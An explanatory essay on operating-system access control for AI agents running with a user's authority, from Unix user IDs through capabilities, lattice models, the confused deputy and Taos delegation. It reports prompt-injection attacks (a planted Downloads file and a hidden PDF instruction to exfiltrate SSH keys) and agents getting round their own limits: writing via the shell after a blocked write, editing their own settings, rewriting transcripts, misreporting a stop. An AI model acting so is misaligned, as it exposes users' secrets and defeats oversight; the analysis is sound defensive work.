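# Operating-system access control for AI agents that act with part of a user's authority

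## What an agent inherits when it runs as its user

Access control determines which programs may read, change or run which files, devices and other programs. On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides this mostly by the user account a program runs under. This works well when several people share a machine, because it protects each person's files from the others' programs. It does far less to protect a person's files from their own programs, including an AI agent running under their account.

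An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs tools in a loop to reach a goal a user has set. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, taken from Simon Willison. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the agent runtime finds the tool requests in that text, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a page, then carries them out on the computer and returns the results to the model as text. The runtime therefore performs all of the agent's actions on the computer, and the operating system treats it like any other program the user has started.

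### How a program gets its permissions

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a user ID for each process, which is a number that stands for an account. Linux keeps several user IDs per process, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page. The real user ID determines who owns the process, the effective user ID determines what it may do with shared resources such as message queues, and the filesystem user ID determines which files it may open. For most programs, these IDs are all the same.

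When a user, Alice, logs in, the system starts a process under her user ID, and the programs she opens afterwards descend from it. To start another program, a process first copies itself with a call named fork, which gives the child copies of the parent's user and group IDs. The child then replaces its own program with the new one through a call named execve, which leaves the real user ID unchanged. (The effective ID can change at this point if the program file carries a "set-user-ID" mark, as a few administrative tools do.) Alice's ID thus passes from her desktop to a terminal window, then to the agent runtime, the shell it opens, and any script that the shell runs, without anyone granting it at each step. Windows differs in the details, but a new process there also normally starts with its parent's identity.

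A process can reach the disk or the network only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel. To read a file, the process names the file and the kind of access it requests. The kernel then compares the process's IDs with the file's owner and group and looks up the permissions stored with the file. On Unix-like systems, these are nine yes-or-no settings: read, write and execute for the owner, the same for a group, and the same for everyone else. *Mandatory Access Control*, a university lecture (Kim, 2026), gives the example of a file owned by Alice with the permissions rw- r-- ---, which let Alice read and write the file, let members of the group Friends read it, and give everyone else no access.

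Alice's private SSH keys, the files that let their holder log in to other machines, usually have even stricter permissions that give access only to their owner. These permissions block every other account on the machine, but not a program that runs as Alice.

Besides file access, the user ID governs such things as which processes a program may send signals to, including an order to terminate. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that under each agent, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. When the researchers asked a model to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it first. All three agents used the same model,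 and the operating system did not block any of them from reading the secret.

The kernel's role in this scheme is that of a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the system allows. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, described the concept and set three requirements: programs must not be able to tamper with the mechanism, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell system of the day, fell short because most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended and because, with its supporting software, it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to examine. Mainstream kernels today are much larger, but Li and colleagues note that seL4, a small research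 kernel, meets the standard.

For agents, a bigger problem than size is that Anderson wanted only to limit each program to what its *user* may do. A kernel that does this perfectly will still let Alice's agent read her SSH keys, because Alice may read them. Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. User accounts implement only the part of this principle that concerns users.

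### Discretionary and mandatory rules

File permissions that the owner can set and change are a form of discretionary access control. NIST, the US government's standards agency, says in its glossary entry *discretionary access control (DAC)* that a subject (a user or program) with access may be free to pass the information on, hand its privileges to others, or change the access rules. In Kim's example, Bob, who belongs to Friends, then copies Alice's file, becomes the owner of the copy, and opens it to Claire, whom Alice had shut out.

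Mandatory access control removes that freedom. A central authority sets rules for the whole system that neither owners nor programs can override. NIST's companion entry, *mandatory access control (MAC)*, gives the example of military secrecy, where the owner of a document cannot reclassify it from top secret to secret. On a personal computer, Alice may be both the owner and the central authority, but she can still set a rule as administrator that the programs she runs as an ordinary user cannot undo.

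### Why an agent worries people more than a word processor

A word processor inherits as much authority as an agent does. If Alice starts one, the kernel would let it read her SSH keys and send them to a stranger. Security researchers complained about this long before there were agents. Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency argued in *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998) that discretionary rules cannot protect even a careful user from a flawed or malicious program, since the program can change the user's settings without the user noticing. They faulted Windows NT for letting a program inherit privileges from the process that started it, however little trust the program deserved.

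The problem has been tolerable for word processors because their developers fix their behaviour in advance. A word processor opens the documents its user picks and some files of its own. An agent's behaviour is not fixed in this way. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, write that agents differ in being nondeterministic, having an arbitrary range of actions, and mixing instructions with data.

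An agent's sequence of actions does not exist until the model produces it. Pirch and colleagues point out that even an installed "skill", a written description of how to do some kind of task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that the plan is often incomplete when a user hands over authority, because the agent learns what it needs as it goes, so nobody can determine the necessary permissions from the plan in advance. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. This is a single case, but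 the assistant needed only permissions its user already had.

Coding agents also write programs and run them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this arbitrary code execution by design. A check inside the agent runtime can inspect the command that starts a program, but the runtime can't control what the program does once it is running. Li and colleagues saw a simple version of this with Gemini CLI, whose file tool blocks writes outside the project folder. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell instead, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

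Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a file, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the user's request and everything it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, all of which put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. All four also enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, which breaks the old rule that the part of a system that handles hostile input should not also guard the files.

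In October 2026 the security company Forever Security found such an attack on a customer's machine. Its *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an instruction file that a website can drop into a visitor's Downloads folder and that coding agents read automatically when they open the folder. In the company's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), OpenAI's Codex changed its own settings and ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to fool, but about half the time it followed a different planted file and sent the user's login token to the attacker. These figures come from a vendor's own tests, and Codex obeys such a file only in a folder it trusts, so they don't measure how often this happens in practice. The attack still exposes a gap, because operating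 systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file.

Documents could carry hostile code before AI agents existed, and Loscocco and colleagues were already warning that the distinction between data and code was vanishing. A user can switch off a word processor's macros and still edit documents, but an agent that could not act on what it reads would be of little use.

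Vendors add their own limits. By default, Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox, an environment where a process and its children can reach only what someone has allowed. Claude Code stops to ask for the user's approval, though this check weakens as people get used to clicking yes. Without such limits, an agent has the user's full authority, which covers everything she can do on the machine, directly or through other programs.

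### Alice's report

Suppose Alice asks an agent to read the receipts in ~/Receipts, write a summary to ~/Reports and send it to her accountant by this evening. The agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to parse the receipts, which are PDFs. Alice also expects, perhaps without saying so, that her SSH keys in ~/.ssh will stay unread and that the receipts will go nowhere else.

Suppose one receipt contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, to send the contents of ~/.ssh to a web address. NVIDIA names that directory as a major target for theft. The sub-agent opens the PDF, which the kernel permits because Alice may read the file, and the hidden instruction enters the model's context. If the model follows it, the runtime starts a shell, which inherits Alice's user ID. The kernel lets the shell open the key file because Alice owns it. The shell then connects to the web address,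 which requires no special permission on a standard Linux setup. The kernel has made every check it should, and all have passed. The shell had to be running as Alice, but it never had to specify which right it was using, an arrangement researchers call ambient authority. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Alice wanted delegation, which means giving the agent some of her authority while the system keeps track of whom the agent is acting for. Her task provides six tests of whether an operating system can support delegation.

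1. *Does the system record which agent acts, and for whom?* Under a plain user account it records only Alice. If a receipt turns up on a public website, the system's logs show her user ID whether she, the agent or the sub-agent sent it. A principal, for Saltzer and Schroeder, is the entity to which a system grants authorisations and therefore its unit of accountability, and Li and colleagues conclude that the agent has no principal of its own. Its transcript is a poor substitute, since Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite theirs in "bypass" mode, which switches permission checks off. A separate account for the agent would answer half the question: the log would name the agent and lose Alice.

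2. *Can it grant a subset of Alice's authority?* The task needs read access to one folder, write access to another, and one message to one recipient. Permission bits cannot express this, because they distinguish between accounts and the agent counts as Alice. How finely a system can cut matters as well. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy under which one summary may go to one person, and a credential that carries over only a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then validate the credential correctly and still deliver to the wrong person.

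3. *Does the grant end, and can Alice revoke it?* Her job is over this evening, but a user ID has no expiry date. Saltzer and Schroeder already considered access on weekdays between nine and four, and they saw the awkward part of revocation: cutting a user off in the middle of a file may be disruptive, and letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive. Linux normally lets the user finish, because the kernel checks the permission bits when a process opens a file and does not repeat the check at each read. Stopping the agent is not certain to work either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success while the process ran on. And no revocation will bring back an email.

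4. *Can a sub-agent get only less?* The PDF parser handles the most dangerous input in the whole task and needs the least authority, enough to read ~/Receipts and return text. Passing on authority in a reduced form that the receiver cannot widen is called attenuation. Fork does the opposite and copies the parent's IDs whole. The agent products behave alike: across all three, in every permission mode, Li and colleagues found that a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, in 45 of 45 runs.

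5. *Are data restricted after the agent has read them?* The agent must read the receipts and must send mail, so a rule about either one alone will not keep the receipts from leaving. Alice needs a rule that follows the contents, which is the business of information-flow control. Saltzer and Schroeder spoke of putting strings on information, and their example is close to hers: someone who gives income details to a tax adviser does not want the adviser to pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They found such systems rare and the mechanisms incomplete. A total ban would fail Alice too, because the summary is made of information from the receipts and has to go out.

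6. *Who sets the limits, and can the agent change them?* If a limit sits in a file that Alice can edit, her agent can normally edit it as well. In bypass mode all three products that Li and colleagues tested wrote to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI did so in a more restricted mode too, though the experiments did not establish whether the products then adopted the changes. In the Downloads attack Codex did adopt them: the new settings applied to the whole computer, and every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. NVIDIA therefore wants agents kept from modifying their configuration files under any circumstances, even when the user clicks to approve the change. Only an edit that the user makes by hand should count.

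## The first models of protection, 1966 to 1988

Researchers working on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s met most of the problems in Alice's task. They worked out how to write down what each program may do, and then found two problems that even a correct table of permissions doesn't prevent. A program can give away data it is allowed to read, and it can become a confused deputy.

### The access matrix

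Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a table that covers almost every permission scheme of the time. Each row stands for a domain, a context in which a program runs with certain powers. Each column stands for an object, such as a file or a process, and the cell where they meet lists what the domain may do to the object. Designers had first added protection to keep users from harming each other, but Lampson observed that the reasons are just as strong for programs. A row can therefore belong to a program, and Alice's agent can have one of its own:

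| Domain | ~/Receipts | ~/Reports | ~/.ssh | Mail to the accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own programs | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | owner, send |
| Agent | read* | write | | send |
| Sub-agent | read | | | |

Under a plain user account, all three rows collapse into the top one.

The asterisk is Lampson's copy flag. A domain may copy a right into another row only if the right carries this flag, and the domain decides whether the copy carries the flag too. Here the agent has passed "read" to the sub-agent without the flag, so the sub-agent can't pass the right on. Lampson wanted the flag so that a program could stop a buggy program under its control from giving access away.

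Domains are objects too, so the full matrix also has columns for the agent and the sub-agent. If Alice's programs have "control" access to the agent, they can delete anything in its row. Deleting an entry there does not remove the copy in the sub-agent's row, so they need control of the sub-agent as well to remove that copy. Lampson left open whether the owner of an object should be able to take away other domains' access to it, though most systems allowed this.

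The matrix meets two of Alice's requirements: it can give the agent a subset of her authority and the sub-agent a smaller subset. But its entries have no end date, and the agent's row does not record that the agent acts for Alice.

### Storing the matrix by column or by row

Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems store only the filled ones. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) points out that a column corresponds to an access list and a row to a capability list.

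An access control list is a column of the access matrix, stored with the object it describes. The list for ~/Receipts would name Alice's programs, the agent and the sub-agent, each with its rights. When a program tries to open the folder, the system looks for the program's identity in the list. The nine Unix permission bits are a shortened access control list with only three entries.

A capability list is a row kept with its program. The term comes from a design that two MIT researchers published in 1966, in which every computation ran with a numbered list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object and specified the permitted actions, such as reading or executing. A program referred to an object by its number in the list, so it could not name an object that wasn't there. The program could also start a subordinate computation with a separate list, grant it some of the program's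 own capabilities with the same or fewer rights, and remove them later. The system refused to grant anything that the program's own list did not imply. This was an early form of attenuation, which the designers wanted for testing programs that were likely to be faulty.

Access control lists and capabilities can hold the same information at any given moment, but they handle a program's requests differently. With an access control list, the program names the object it wants, and the system uses the program's identity to determine whether it has permission. With a capability, the program supplies the permission as part of the request.

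Many systems combine access lists and capabilities. As Lampson describes it, the system checks an access list once and then gives the program a capability for all later accesses. Programmers call this opening a file. This is why Linux normally doesn't repeat its permission check at every read. Capsicum, a much later sandboxing system, builds on this similarity between open files and capabilities.

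### Whether a right can leak

Before Alice gives the agent a right that it can pass on, she may want to know where that right could end up. Harrison and colleagues framed this question mathematically, using a model with a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells of the access matrix. If they are, it runs a fixed sequence of operations, which can enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject (an active entity such as a process, with its own row), and create or destroy an object.

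A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. An owner can always give rights away, so asking whether a matrix is safe is only useful after removing the owner and any other subjects trusted not to give rights away.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system and every starting matrix, whether a right can leak. Their proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of access rights. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. The subject's rights over itself represent the symbol in the cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. The commands change the rights exactly as the machine would change its tape. One particular right leaks if and only if the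 machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for all machines.

The construction needs an unlimited supply of new subjects because the tape has to grow. If no command can create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. This restriction is too tight for real systems, since even creating a file on Unix takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. The single-operation problem is NP-complete when the commands are part of the input. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the original proof of NP-completeness had wrongly ignored deletions, and repaired it.

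The question is easier to answer under other restrictions. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which an algorithm can answer it in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*.

Particular systems can still be proved safe despite the theorem, but in practice the rules for passing on rights have to be simple enough to analyse. This matters for agents because a runtime that lets a model start sub-agents on demand creates subjects without a fixed limit. In Alice's matrix, the sub-agent's row is easy to analyse because its read right has no copy flag, so the sub-agent can't pass that right to anyone.

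### The confinement problem

The sub-agent can still pass on what it has read. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who calls a service, a program owned by someone else, and gives it confidential data to work on. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the service can send the data to its owner. The customer will generally see no sign of this leak, whereas a service that does its job badly at least produces wrong results. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

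Lampson listed ways a service could leak a user's data to the service's owner. The service could store the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could encode the data in the user's bill, because the owner gets a copy. If the system does not allow a file to be open for reading and writing at the same time, the service could signal by opening and closing a file while another program tests whether the file is free. It could also vary its load on the computer, so that another program can read the message from changes in the computer's speed.

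Lampson divided these into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. He thought the channel that used the computer's speed might be very slow. Twenty years later, Sandhu (1993) wrote in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that covert channels could carry several million bits per second on systems that take no measures against them.

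The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. A more workable rule lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts and requires the system to confine any others it calls. The caller must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, a requirement Lampson called masking.

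This scheme suits Alice's PDF parser well because the parser doesn't need to remember anything between calls or contact anyone but the agent that called it. A confined parser could not send the receipts to a stranger, even if it followed a hidden instruction to do so. But confinement only limits where data can go. It doesn't make the text the parser has to return any more trustworthy, and this text can carry the hidden instruction to the main agent.

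The main agent is harder to confine because it has to send mail. Like the service's bill, its message to the accountant is required by the task but can carry more information than it should. Under the masking rule, Alice would have to determine the message herself, for instance by reading it before it is sent. Lampson also suggested restricting the form of the bill, which could cut the hidden information to a few bits or tens of bits. Similarly, a report with only one total for each type of expense would give a misled agent much less room to hide information than free text with attachments.

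### Labels and one-way flows

Another approach is to label all data and restrict its movement across the whole system. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the best-known model of this kind, which Sandhu reduces to two inequalities. Let λ(s) be the label of a subject s, a running program, and λ(o) the label of an object o:

- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

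Information can then flow only upwards, from less secret labels to more secret ones. A request must satisfy both these rules and the access matrix. The rules are stricter for programs than for people. An officer with a secret clearance may write an unclassified document, but a program running at the secret level may not, because it might contain hostile code.

The labels can be sets of categories instead of levels on a single scale from public to top secret. One label is then greater than or equal to another if it contains all the other's categories. Labels ordered this way form a lattice, which means that any two labels have a lowest label at or above both and a highest label at or below both.

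Biba proposed a mirror image of this model to protect integrity, meaning that data stay free of improper changes. With ω for integrity labels, the inequalities point the other way:

- s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- s may write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

A trustworthy program therefore can't read untrustworthy data, and an untrustworthy program can't change trustworthy data.

To apply both models to the report, let R be a category for receipts and K one for keys. The receipts, the reports folder and the mail channel to the accountant have the secrecy label {R}. The SSH keys have {K}, and the agent's settings and the open web have the empty label { }. The keys and the settings have high integrity, and everything else has low integrity, including the receipts, which came from strangers. The agent runs with secrecy label {R} and low integrity, because a high-integrity agent could not read the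 receipts.

| Step | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts | yes | yes |
| Write the summary to ~/Reports | yes | yes |
| Mail the accountant | yes | yes |
| Read ~/.ssh | no: {R} does not contain {K} | yes: low ≤ high |
| Send receipts to an unknown web address | no: { } does not contain {R} | yes: low ≥ low |
| Change the agent's own settings | no: { } does not contain {R} | no: low is below high |

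With these labels, Bell–LaPadula stops the hidden instruction twice, when the agent tries to read the keys and again when it tries to reach the web address. It protects the settings only by accident. An agent working in the Downloads folder with an empty secrecy label could change them under Bell–LaPadula, and only Biba's rule would stop it. A system can enforce both models at once with separate labels, and Sandhu shows that the combination is equivalent to a single larger lattice.

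This works only because someone gave the accountant's mail channel the label {R} in advance. If all outgoing mail counted as public, the rules would block the report along with the theft. The labels are also coarse. The summary and the original receipts both carry {R}, so the agent may send the accountant either one, any number of times and on any date. The agent also could not look up an exchange rate on the web, because the request itself might carry data out. If Alice's accounting software had a high integrity label, it could not read the low-integrity summary.

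Alice also can't add a label for this evening's job. In the formal definition that Sandhu uses, users can create and delete objects, but the set of labels is fixed. Later systems let users create their own labels. A lattice also can't express a flow that is acceptable only through an intermediary, as when secret data may become public only after a sanitising program has cleaned it. If a lattice permits flows from secret to the sanitiser and from the sanitiser to public, it must also permit the direct flow from secret to public. System designers therefore treat sanitisers as exceptions to the rules. In Alice's case, the agent is the sanitiser because it turns private receipts into a summary fit to send, and attackers use prompt injection to try to corrupt its judgement.

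Biba also described a version in which a program's integrity level drops to match any lower-integrity data it reads. Under that rule, Alice's agent could edit its settings only until it opened the first receipt.

### The confused deputy

A program can also go wrong without leaking anything. In *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events happened about eleven years earlier.

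Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file named (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. One user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file for writing because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

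According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong when the company granted the license. No simple check on file names would have fixed it. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some could legitimately write in SYSX. A check for (SYSX)BILL alone would have missed the other sensitive files there.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and it could not specify which one it was using. Both were ambient authority, meaning that they applied to every request to open a file, and a request succeeded if either was enough.

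Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Capabilities would have prevented the error because a capability both names a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would have written its statistics with its own capability and its debugging output with one supplied by the user, so there would have been no ambiguity about which authority applied. The user had no right to write to the billing file and so could not have supplied a capability for it, and the text "(SYSX)BILL" alone would not have opened the file.

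The shell in Alice's example makes a similar mistake when it opens ~/.ssh, because it uses Alice's authority to open files that a stranger named. Capabilities would prevent this too. If the agent holds capabilities only for the receipts, the reports folder and the accountant's mailbox, it can't follow an instruction to read the keys, because knowing a file's name doesn't give it access.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler fails when the agent legitimately holds every capability the attack requires. Suppose Alice often asks the agent to send messages, so its mail capability lets it write to anyone. If a hidden instruction tells it to send the receipts to a stranger, it uses valid capabilities both to read the receipts and to send them. Hardy's compiler lacked only a way to specify on whose behalf it was writing each file. An agent following an injected instruction can specify this, but the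 attacker has changed what it is trying to do.

A narrower capability still helps. If the agent can write only to the accountant, the worst outcome is that the accountant receives receipts or other text that Alice didn't mean to send. The capability doesn't restrict what the message contains, so the confinement problem remains.

### Revocation and the question of who holds what

The standard objection to capabilities is that holders can copy them freely, which makes it hard to revoke access or control its spread. The reading notes *Protection of Information* list this among the drawbacks in Saltzer and Schroeder's account. If ~/Receipts has an access control list, Alice can revoke the agent's access by deleting its entry, but with capabilities she might have to find every copy that the agent has passed on.

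One reply is to give the agent a capability for an intermediary object instead of the folder. The intermediary passes read requests to the folder, and Alice keeps a separate capability that switches the intermediary off. If the agent shares its access with the sub-agent, the sub-agent must also go through the intermediary, so switching it off stops both. A timer could switch it off this evening. Security researchers call such an object a caretaker, and Alan Karp notes in the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems* (2026) that any capability system can use one.

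Some earlier analyses appeared to prove that capability systems could not enforce revocation, confinement or rules like those of Bell and LaPadula. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, reply that these analyses consider only which programs and objects have access to which others, and not what an object does with the requests it receives. When Alice switches off the intermediary, such an analysis would still show a path from the agent to the folder, but no data can pass along it.

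This answers the claim that revocation is impossible, but Alice must set up the intermediary before she grants access, because she can't insert one into a direct capability that the agent already holds. Every request also takes an extra step.

Some security specialists doubt that capability-based solutions work outside carefully chosen examples. Meijer's mailing-list post *Capability Myths Demolished* (2015), named after a paper that defends capabilities, quotes Peter Gutmann's complaint that the defence relies on theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. Hardy, however, had helped to build KeyKOS, an operating system that used capabilities throughout, and reported that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists. Hardy also warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.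 That warning is relevant to adding capabilities to Linux or Windows, where access control is still based on user accounts.

Another objection to capabilities is that they make it harder to see who has access to a file. An access control list on ~/.ssh shows immediately who can read the keys, while a capability system would have to search every program's list. However, capabilities make it easier to see what an agent can reach, since this is recorded in the agent's own list. Alice needs to know both who can read the keys and what each agent can reach.

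If Alice gives each agent a separate intermediary, she can cut off one agent without affecting the others, and each intermediary can log its requests. But if an agent shares its capability with a sub-agent, the log shows only that a request came through that agent's intermediary, not which of the two made it or for whom.

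## Early systems that recorded who acts for whom

To support delegation, a system has to identify both the agent making each request and the person it acts for. Unix and Windows have long let programs act under someone else's identity, but they check only one identity at a time. Taos, a research operating system of the early 1990s, could check both.

### Borrowed identities in Unix and Windows

A set-user-ID program on Unix runs with the authority of the account that owns the program file, whoever starts it. Suppose an administrator installs Alice's agent this way under an account named "agent". When Alice starts it, the process keeps her user ID as its real user ID, but its effective user ID becomes that of "agent". Linux usually uses the effective ID to decide what a process may do (*Credentials in Linux*, Linux kernel documentation), so when the process opens a file, the kernel checks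 whether "agent" has permission.

The process carries both identities, but a file's permissions can't require the two together. It can also switch between them. Linux saves a copy of the program owner's ID, and according to the Linux manual, the program can switch its effective ID back and forth between this copy and the real ID. An agent misled by a receipt could switch to Alice's ID and read her SSH keys. Tymshare gave its programs a similar choice after the compiler incident, which helps only if the program chooses correctly.

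The sudo command runs another command under a different account if a security policy allows it. Sudo looks up the policy using the ID of the person who typed the command, according to Arch Linux's *SUDO(8)*. If Alice uses sudo to start her agent under the "agent" account, her identity determines whether it may start. After that, the kernel checks only what the "agent" account may do. Policies and plugins may log each attempt to run the command (Sudo, 2023). Such a log can connect the agent to Alice, but file permissions can't refer to the log.

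Windows lets a server act for a client through a mechanism called impersonation. Each process has an access token, which Microsoft's *Access Tokens* describes as an object holding the user's identity, groups and privileges. A thread, one of the sequences of instructions running in a process, can also hold a client's token. When it does, Windows uses the client's token for access checks and, according to Microsoft's *Impersonation Tokens*, for the information about the client in log entries.

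If Alice's agent impersonates her, the kernel decides on access using only Alice's identity. Microsoft's *Client Impersonation and Delegation* states that an impersonating server can do "precisely what the client can do", so impersonation alone does not limit the agent to part of her authority. A program can make a restricted copy of Alice's access token, with some groups disabled or privileges deleted, but the copy still identifies only Alice.

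### The "speaks for" relation

The Taos operating system ran on networked workstations at a research centre of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes its security design, and *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents much of the theory. A file server on such a network receives requests through machines that may not be equally trustworthy, so it must identify both the user and the machine the user is working through.

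The design rests on a logic of principals and statements. "A says S" means that principal A supports the statement S, which can be a request such as "read this file". "A ⇒ B", pronounced "A speaks for B", means that any statement A makes counts as B's too:

- if (A ⇒ B) and (A says S) then (B says S)

For example, an encryption key can speak for its owner, and a member can speak for a group. Only a channel, such as a key or a network connection, can make a statement directly to a computer. To attribute a request to a user named Bob, a server must therefore prove that the channel that carried the request speaks for Bob.

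A principal can give away all its authority under what Wobber and colleagues call the handoff axiom:

- if A says (B ⇒ A) then (B ⇒ A)

After a handoff, B's requests count as A's, and the result no longer mentions B. This has the same drawback as Windows impersonation.

Delegation keeps both names, using two kinds of compound principal. "B | A" means B quoting A, and it makes a statement whenever B says that A says it. This doesn't prove that A said anything, because B could be mistaken or lying, as Lampson and colleagues point out. "B for A" means B acting on A's behalf, which requires A's authorisation. The delegation axiom connects the two:

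- if A says ((B | A) ⇒ (B for A)) then ((B | A) ⇒ (B for A))

Once A has authorised B in this way, anything B says while quoting A counts as a statement by "B for A".

B has to quote A so that it doesn't use the delegated authority by accident. Hardy's compiler could have written its statistics in its own name and its debugging output while quoting the user. An access list that allowed writes to the billing file by the compiler itself, but not by the compiler acting for that user, would have prevented the damage.

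In the 1992 theory, B must also accept the delegation, because B adds its own authority to A's. Taos used the simpler axiom above, but a program still had to call a function named Claim before using delegated authority.

### Roles that reduce authority

A principal can limit itself by adopting a role. "Bob as Admin" is Bob acting as an administrator, and the rule for roles is:

- A ⇒ (A as R)

Bob can do anything that "Bob as Admin" can do, but "Bob as Admin" may not be able to do everything Bob can. A role has no permissions of its own. It reduces Bob's authority only if the access lists grant less to Bob in that role than to Bob himself. Taos users usually logged in with the role "normal user", and administrators took on other roles when they needed sensitive files.

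Programs can have roles too. Before Taos gave a program a role, it computed a short digest of the program's code and checked a signed certificate stating which program the digest belonged to. The program could then run as, for example, "WS as telnet-server", where WS is the workstation. This resembles running a set-user-ID program, but Taos had a stronger guarantee about which code was running and did not give the program all the machine's rights.

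### One request, from login to access check

Wobber and colleagues trace a request that Bob sends from a machine called Vax4 to a file server. In the formulas, each K is a key that belongs to the principal it is named after.

1. When Vax4 starts, it creates a new key, Kws, for the machine together with its operating system, OS. It signs a boot certificate: (Kvax4 as OS) says (Kws ⇒ (Kvax4 as OS)).
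2. When Bob logs in, his key signs a delegation certificate to the workstation: Kbob says ((Kws | Kbob) ⇒ (Kws for Kbob)).
3. Bob's session sends a request, RQ, over a channel named Cbob. The workstation supplies a certificate for the channel: (Kws | Kbob) says (Cbob ⇒ (Kws for Kbob)).
4. The server applies the delegation axiom to Bob's certificate, so the channel certificate now counts as a statement by "Kws for Kbob". By the handoff axiom, Cbob speaks for that principal, and the server concludes: (Kws for Kbob) says RQ.
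5. The boot certificate links Kws to Vax4's permanent key. Certificates from an authority that the server trusts then link the permanent keys to names, which gives: ((Vax4 as OS) for Bob) says RQ.
6. The server compares this principal with the file's access list. It grants the request if the principal speaks for one on the list that has the necessary right.

In the access-checking method that Lampson and colleagues describe, an access-list entry can match a request only if both have the same number of principals joined by "for". An entry for Bob alone would not admit Vax4 acting for Bob, so the file's owner can decide which machines or programs may act for Bob.

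Bob's login certificate lasts for days, so the workstation does not need to keep his key in memory. To prevent misuse after he leaves, the certificate also depends on a temporary session key, which the workstation discards when he logs out. The remaining credentials then expire within about 30 minutes.

### What Taos cost and how people used it

Taos managed credentials through an operating-system component on each machine called the authentication agent, which was not an AI agent. It kept the keys, signed certificates and checked those from other machines. Programs sent only a number with each request. If the receiver did not recognise the number, its authentication agent requested the credentials from the sender's and cached the result.

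Wobber and colleagues measured three operations on machines whose processors ran about 2.5 million instructions per second:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| First request to a server after an ordinary login | 143 ms |
| Delegation to a user logged in on another machine | 671 ms |
| First request using the delegated authority | 276 ms |

Later requests were much faster because the server could reuse the result for up to 30 minutes. Most of the delay came from computation, including 248 ms for each new public-key signature, so faster processors have since removed much of it.

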